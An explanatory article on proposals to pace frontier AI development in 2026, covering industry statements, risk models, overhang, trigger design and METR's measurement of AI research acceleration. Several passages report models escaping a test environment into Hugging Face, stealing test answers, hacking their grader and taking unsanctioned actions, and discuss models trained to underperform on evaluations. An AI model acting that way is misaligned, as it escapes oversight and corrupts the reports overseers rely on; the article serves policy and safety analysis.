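# Pacing the frontier: slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up

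## What pacing means and how it became a mainstream proposal

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting progress. Its supporters want developers to have time to make each generation of AI systems safe, and outsiders to have time to check that work, before a more capable generation arrives. For years these supporters were mainly academics, campaigners and sceptics of the industry. In the summer of 2026 senior scientists at the largest US developers took up the idea, and on 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours of one another.

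### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it with a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts huge quantities of text, then so that it does well on tasks such as writing software. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. A model works as an agent when it carries out a long job with tools such as a web browser or a company's code. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips, and every company has to split its chips between building the next model, running experiments and serving customers.

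Alignment is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. Misalignment may not show until a model gains more autonomy or capability, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Safety lag occurs when models have become more capable than current safety methods can reliably handle.

Companies also use models in-house before they release them, and some models never go on sale. The capability frontier, the level of the most advanced models, can therefore be well beyond anything the public can try. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they stole the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable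 research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release.

Internal use matters most when the work is AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do that research faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. The speedup rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

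The models were weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested them on 127 moments from real research sessions in which the human's next move had been strong, and an AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The company concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

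### Pause, ban and delayed release

A pause, the extreme case of pacing, is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities. The best-known call for one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), proposed at least six months. Amodei wants something milder. In the September essay, pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely.

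In practice, pausing and slowing overlap more than these definitions suggest. A company can halt one training run for a few weeks as part of slowing down overall. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

A ban would keep AI development illegal until somebody shows that it should be legal, whereas pacing lets development continue at a limited rate unless something goes wrong. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The call has drawn about 134,000 signatures. The ban would have no end date and could be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and with strong public support. *AI's most powerful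 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed both to force a pause and to outlaw the most advanced AI.

Delaying public release differs from all of these measures because it restricts customers' access to a model but not the developer's own use of it. In mid-2026 the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Neither step, by itself, kept a developer from using its best model to build the next one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who does not favour a slowdown, raised this objection to Anthropic in June. He argued that if the company wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using its own top model for frontier research and give everyone else access. He thought that the frontier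 would then stand still "by definition". However, it could still advance, since the company's staff could make progress with older models or with none, and rivals could use the top model to overtake the company.

### The 2023 letter and the companies' own promises

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, and it eventually received 31,810 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, The Decoder reported in *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. They asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the six months, developers and independent experts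 would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

The request was narrower than is commonly believed. The signatories wanted a step back from the race to ever-larger models, and said explicitly that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. They also pointed out that OpenAI had said it might at some point be important for leading developers to limit the growth of the compute used for new models, and wrote that this point had arrived.

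Developers kept training larger models. Amodei still thinks the proposal "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. As late as January 2026, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going. He wrote this in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

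Companies did promise to stop building if their safeguards fell behind. The top risk tier in OpenAI's safety policies is "critical", and the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside safety experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed that threshold, Nolan reported. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, though the company did deactivate and encrypt the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it. A company that makes this kind of promise also decides whether the condition has been met.

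### The July 2026 statement

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, three disclosures moved opinion inside the industry. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure followed on 21 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach that had felt "visceral" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

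A week later, employees of the rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society, they wrote, may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical means and the institutions for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

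The statement had 1,386 signatories by September. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao), Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

The signatures were unevenly spread across companies, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was conspicuously missing. A plain-text copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In a newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a rough count from the same day that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's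 (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The staff totals come from LinkedIn and cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion among the people who train models. The seniority of the signatories is better evidence.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party to back it. "They don't want a pause," he said. Their statement did not ask any company to slow down or propose a rate, a date or a trigger. Mowshowitz thought this restraint was the statement's great strength, since people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

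Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, read the same restraint as playing down the danger. Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, Soares wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would open a statement about it by praising the better commutes. Both readings seem right. The wording was loose enough to win the support of a thousand insiders, so a signature is much stronger evidence that someone supports having the means to slow AI development than that they support using them.

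### 12 September 2026

The shift from wanting the option to slow down to wanting an actual slowdown took about six weeks. In early September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned with a public warning. Fortune (2026) reported that models in internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

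Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. It rests on two worries, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it assumes that alignment improves little while capabilities grow quickly.

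The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, a continuing place inside the company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
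2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Their presence lets outsiders confirm that a company has slowed down when it says it has, but does not by itself slow development.

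An hour after publication, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz describes Musk as a newcomer to industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks the 2023 letter. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to have evaluators with the same kind of access; *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his post. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. The four had endorsed a direction, but it remained open whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

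Critics doubted the motives as well as the plan. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the announcement was either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies under regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The signatories of 2023 had likewise written that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

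### Why one company cannot do it alone

Any company could take up Sacks's dare and slow its own development tomorrow, but it could not make the others slow down. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who leads the race.

Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each of two competing companies can win customers by racing ahead if its rival slows down, and would lose customers by slowing down if its rival races. Racing therefore looks better whatever the rival does, so both companies race, although both would prefer that they had both slowed down.

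Anthropic's stated position does not quite fit that pattern. The company wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that really prefers joint restraint to winning alone is in what game theorists call an assurance game, where it will hold back once it trusts the others to do so. Good inspection might be enough to secure restraint in an assurance game, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. Nobody has tested Anthropic's offer yet, and the company itself described the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

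The same problem arises between countries. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability level. Amodei treats the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects without the same restraint pull ahead.

*Correction: in the paragraph on Soares, the sentence that begins "Both readings" should begin "Both readings fit the text: the wording was loose enough".*

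## When extra time makes AI safer, and when it does not

A company or country that slows down gives up some of its lead in the hope that safety research will catch up. Whether the extra time makes AI safer depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models and how dangerous those models are in the meantime.

### Two lines at different speeds

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) borrows a simple model from Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about safety in a personal capacity. In this model, a developer's capability frontier is the level of capability it has reached, and its safety range is the highest level it can handle safely. Both rise over time. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays below the safety range, and a safety lag begins when the frontier crosses it.

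Slowing the frontier can let safety work catch up, as a hypothetical example shows. The frontier stands at 100 points and the safety range at 94, so the developer is 6 points behind on safety. If the frontier climbs by 3 points a month and the safety range by 2, the gap grows to 18 points after a year. If the developer instead slows the frontier to 1 point a month from the start, and safety research continues at the same pace, the gap shrinks by a point a month and closes after six months, when both stand at 106.

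Safety research may slow down too, however, because researchers learn partly from stronger models. In the extreme case, all safety progress comes from those models, and the safety range grows by, say, two thirds of a point for every point the frontier gains. Slowing the frontier then slows the safety range in proportion. The developer reaches level 136 after three years instead of one, but its safety range is 18 points behind the frontier in both cases.

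| Where safety progress comes from | Frontier gains 3 points a month | Frontier gains 1 point a month | Frontier pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone: 2 points a month | Gap grows by 1 a month | Gap closes in 6 months | Gap closes in 3 months |
| Stronger models alone: 2/3 point per point of capability | Gap grows by 1 a month | Gap grows by 1/3 a month | Gap stays at 6 |
| Both: 1 point a month, plus 1/3 point per point of capability | Gap grows by 1 a month | Gap closes in 18 months | Gap closes in 6 months |

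In general, if the safety range gains *a* points a month from time alone and *b* points (less than one) for every point of capability, the gap closes whenever the frontier moves more slowly than *a* / (1 − *b*) points a month. When both sources contribute, as in the last row, that limit is 1.5 points a month. If safety gains come only from stronger models, *a* is zero and the gap does not close at any speed.

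There are decent reasons to think that *b* is large. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede, findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems can do alignment research themselves, which both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included in their plans. But *a* is zero only if researchers learn everything they can from a model on the day it arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development. Each model is then replaced in half the time, so researchers learn less from it and know less when they reach each later level. Carlsmith thinks that even if AIs do nearly all the alignment work, it matters how long they have to do it.

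Much of safety research consists of finding out where the two lines are, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such tests are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by holding back a model that fails them.

### Danger per month and danger per step

A safety lag makes disaster more likely but not certain, and it matters whether the danger comes from having a model or from building the next one. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating the two. State hazard is the danger of keeping an existing model running. It builds up month by month, because a misaligned model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before.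 It builds up with each gain in capability, no matter how long the gain takes.

Slowing down can increase the total risk of catastrophe, because it spreads the same steps over more months. Suppose that the model now in use carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month, and that training the next one carries a 6% chance. A developer that trains the next model after one year runs a risk of roughly 2.4% plus 6%, or 8.4%. If it waits two years, the risk rises to 4.8% plus 6%, or 10.8%. The extra year helps only if somebody uses it to learn something that lowers the risk. If safety research halves the danger of training the next model, the two-year total falls to 7.8%, even if the research does nothing for the model already in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which a slower developer knows more at each level but also spends longer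 at that level.

Gan writes the monthly hazard as

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge, on a scale where adding about 0.69 halves the danger. In the basic version, knowledge gained on one model protects against all later ones too. This gives a test for any single month of delay. Let A be all the hazard still ahead, *m* the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the hazard of standing still for that month. The delay lowers total risk if *m* × A is greater than *w*.

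Suppose A is 0.5, research removes 5% of it a month, and standing still adds a risk *w* of 0.005 a month. A month of delay then removes 0.025 of risk, five times what it adds. Much later, with a more dangerous model in use and most of the steps already taken, A might be 0.1 and *w* 0.02. A month of delay would then remove 0.005 of risk and add four times that.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. The canyon is a pure step hazard because the danger depends on where the car is, not on how long it has been driving, so a slower car goes over the same edge a little later. Slowing down makes sense in ordinary fog because the driver can then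 stop within the few metres they can see. Häggström evidently thinks that nobody can see that far ahead in AI development, while Amodei thinks that current models reveal quite a lot about what is coming. The comparison also makes stopping look safer than it is, because a parked car is in no danger from the canyon, whereas the models already in use still carry their state hazard during a pause.

### What has to be true for a delay to help

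If safety research achieves nothing on today's models, *m* is zero and a pause only adds months of exposure. The value of a pause therefore depends on how productive the research is. Gan notes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard, and opinions differ widely. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replied that getting the risk very small would take many years, with or without AI to speed up the research. They may disagree partly about how small is small enough, but they seem to disagree mostly about *m*.

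Even productive safety research needs people and chips. A company that pauses could use all its chips, including those that had been doing safety research, to serve paying customers. Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge would then grow at half its usual rate, but at about twice its usual rate if the chips freed from capability research went to safety research instead. Staffing may be a tighter limit than chips. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who believed that only about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on alignment and control for recursive self-improvement. Shavit thought that OpenAI could not hire fast enough to close the gap and that management would have to move existing researchers to this work.

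Safety researchers would have plenty to do with the extra time. Shavit suggested building better monitors and studying when models collude. He also proposed removing every known opportunity to cheat from a set of old training tasks, training a model on them, and seeing whether it still cheats. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, would use the time to develop better ways to look inside models and to let outside auditors practice.

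The timing of a delay also matters. It does the most good shortly before the dangerous period, when nearly all the risk still lies ahead and the models in use are fairly harmless. Gan estimates that an extra month is worth less and less as capabilities rise, and that near the end it does harm. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. For many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Gan's and Bostrom's models differ in what they count as a loss, but much also depends on whether stronger AI makes safety research more productive and whether early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumed both, the best time for a year-long pause moved well into the period of rapid progress, but assuming only one hardly changed it.

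Lastly, another developer may take the steps that the careful one has put off. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its lead for safety work, and the time runs out when the next developer catches up. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A developer that overtakes brings its own state and step hazards, and may have a lower safety range. The benefit that remains is any safety research the slower company has published, since its rivals can use it too.

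### Would a pause have helped in 2023?

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early, which amounts to saying that *m* was close to zero then. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

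Mo Bavarian, a longtime capabilities researcher at OpenAI, wrote that alignment work had seemed premature a few years ago because much of it was likely to prove useless for the systems that would eventually matter. He now considers it the most critical problem there is. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, agrees that it is the most critical problem now, but thinks early work was always valuable because much of it takes a long time and researchers cannot do it all in parallel.

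The argument was already familiar before the letter. Three months earlier, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), a list of objections and replies, included the idea that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system arrives, so developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. The idea has some merit, but it is hard to know when to apply it. Next year's models will nearly always be better to study than this year's, and someone in 2029 could say about the models of 2026 what Amodei says about those of 2023. The prospect of better models to study is a reason to delay a pause only while the steps in between are fairly safe.

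The bacteria comparison also applies only to technical research. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis of new technologies in general, counts laws and institutions, along with safety research, among the things that need time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several of the worst risks call for a social response more than a technical one, such as keeping AI away from people who would misuse it or stopping a losing country from starting a war. Democracies legislate slowly, and better models do not speed them up much. This legal and social work did not have to wait for capable agents. The signatories who called for a six-month pause in 2023 wanted it to produce audited safety protocols, similar to the common standards and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in 2026.

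On the other hand, the companies still had no common standards when Amodei's essay appeared, more than three years after the letter. Six more months probably wouldn't have made the difference, because the companies weren't willing to agree on standards, and time alone doesn't change that. So Amodei is probably right that a month of delay improves technical safety more now than it did in 2023, but his comparison doesn't show that a month in 2023 would have done nothing for safety.

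### Overhang

A slowdown can also make later development more dangerous by creating an overhang, a buildup of unused computing power or ideas that allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will have four times as much after a one-year pause. Ideas accumulate too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years of work on algorithms alone would let a developer match an old model with an eighth of the compute, or build a far stronger one with the same amount.

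A jump like that skips the intermediate models that safety researchers would have learned from. It also cancels out part of the time gained. Suppose a pause adds twelve months now, but the rush afterwards shortens a later, more dangerous period by six months. If a month of safety work in that later period is worth two months of it now, the pause has no net benefit. A more sweeping objection on Grace's list is that quick progress now is safer because it keeps later progress smooth.

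How bad the overhang gets depends on how the slowdown ends. In Gan's scenario, the developer returns to its old pace after a year's pause. That pace now takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, so the spare chips can go to safety research. Carlsmith likewise warns against thinking of a slowdown as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a short pause with a fixed end date, but a much weaker one to a lasting speed limit. The limit has to last, however, and the temptation to break it grows as unused chips accumulate.

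### Losing ground to less careful developers

Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that people who campaign for a slowdown have most influence over American companies, especially the conscientious ones, so reckless developers elsewhere would build advanced AI first. In a two-country example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does, and you also like the other country's world order less. If the other country is certain to rush, yours should rush too. But if neither rushes, the chance of extinction might be 10%, so rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk for everyone, including your own country.

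Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would get what it wants. A small lead may not bring military dominance, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and misuse and war would remain dangers even if the AI obeyed its makers. Carlsmith accepts some of this, but thinks the AI safety community has been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown might help authoritarian states, perhaps permanently.

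According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, a global moratorium would need a global government to enforce it, and such a government could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith also worries about concentrated power, mainly in schemes that merge all AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military supremacy. This worry applies much less to ordinary domestic regulation, because a regulator would not need its own AI models, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any.

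### The cost in lives and growth

Delay also postpones any benefits of advanced AI. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom takes the standpoint of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. From that standpoint, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and Carlsmith reports that in Bostrom's models the best delay is generally a few years at most.

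In this kind of calculation, the value of a delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it, not on how high the risk is at the start. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the chance that something other than AI ends or permanently ruins civilisation at 0.1% a year. Even on the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would abolish both risks at once, he calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure is for people who care mostly about future generations. By the same arithmetic, people alive today should refuse a delay that lowers a 50% risk by only 0.2 points a year, but accept one that lowers a 5% risk by 2 points a year.

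Carlsmith thinks that safety research could easily clear this bar for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom's bar is more than three times higher because he assumes that the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, a figure Carlsmith considers too high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) made waiting look even less risky. It compared a fall of about 1% in AI risk for each year of delay with an increase of just 0.0001% in the risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. That comparison leaves out nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which account for nearly all of Carlsmith's 0.1%. The paper considers man-made risks separately and concludes that they are too small to justify hurrying. If AI makes pandemics more likely during the delay, waiting is riskier than either calculation suggests.

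A slowdown at the frontier need not mean a slowdown everywhere. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, want any pacing to shift people and chips from the riskiest automated research to spreading existing AI through the economy, and to safety and defence work that would let capabilities advance again. A critic of the current pace told Reed in an interview that there is a "product overhang", meaning that society is still far from making full use of the models it already has. This suggests that ordinary growth could continue during a slowdown, but it is less reassuring for somebody with a disease that only a much better model could help to cure.

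Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies. One of her examples is the US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. This is evidence that slowing down is possible, but also that caution can last for decades and do terrible harm.

### Doubts that runaway self-improvement is near

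The case for slowing down soon depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, since the danger is greatest if AI is about to speed up its own development. Fist and Khan list reasons why it might not. Research could run short of compute or data, or each further discovery could take more effort than the last. Skill at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, might not carry over to messier work. They note that, as of August 2026, an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own figures suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. In a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI models, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Amodei's statement that progress had become drastically faster came in September 2026 and was based on what the companies could see internally.

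People who expect several more years of ordinary progress have good reason to save a slowdown for later, when there will be better models to study and more danger to avert. They still have reason to prepare now, and waiting does not remove the risks that already exist, since the Hugging Face break-in happened at the present speed of development. Fist and Khan propose that governments set concrete thresholds in advance for how much automated AI research is too much. Sceptics would lose little by accepting such thresholds, because if they are right about the bottlenecks, no company will reach the thresholds or have to slow down.

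## Deciding when to slow down and when to speed up again

A usable trigger for a slowdown needs a measurable quantity, a threshold set in advance, a named decision-maker who must take a specified action when the threshold is crossed, and a condition for going back to normal. Suppose a company promises to stop training larger models if an outside laboratory finds that its best model can break into more than 10% of a set of test networks, and to resume once its safeguards block nearly all of those attacks in a repeat test. Anyone who sees the results can tell whether the company has kept its promise. Without a fixed threshold, the company could call each new result acceptable as it came in, and it could resume whenever the pause became expensive if it didn't have to pass the repeat test first.

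*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing risk thresholds with safeguard thresholds, drawing on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. When a measure of risk reaches its threshold, the developer's safeguards should meet the matching threshold, and a developer that cannot manage this should pause until it can. The paper also recommends a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

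Few companies have set definite conditions for pausing development. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

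These scores are for documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. Discretion is also defensible, because nobody in 2023 could have written a precise test for the models of 2026. But when a company has only promised to consider pausing, outsiders cannot show that it has broken its promise.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Most safety policies start from tests of what a model can do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the specialists, perhaps only hundreds worldwide, whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. Such tests are attractive as triggers because evaluators can run them before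 release and a bad result points to the missing safeguard.

The tests become less useful as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Once every new model passes a test, the test can show that a model has crossed the threshold but not by how much.

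A developer could also cheat by training its models to do badly on purpose when evaluators test their research skills. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, says auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the same tasks, which would bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Keeping some of the test questions private would also help.

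Anthropic has partly given up on naming the tests in advance, writing that it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

### The speed of AI-assisted research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, it makes sense to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lines of code are the easiest thing to count but a poor measure of this. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines a day as before, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

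Anthropic's policy therefore focuses on the models that the research produces. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. The earlier rate is the fastest that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

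Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If a developer's training compute triples in a normal year, and better methods triple what it gets out of each unit of compute, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the researchers must then be working far more than twice as fast. If compute still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, equal to three normal years of discoveries. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, also allowed for the easiest discoveries running out and very tentatively estimated a speedup of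 about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speedup at around twelvefold.

### METR's measurement

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

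The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
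| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the low figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

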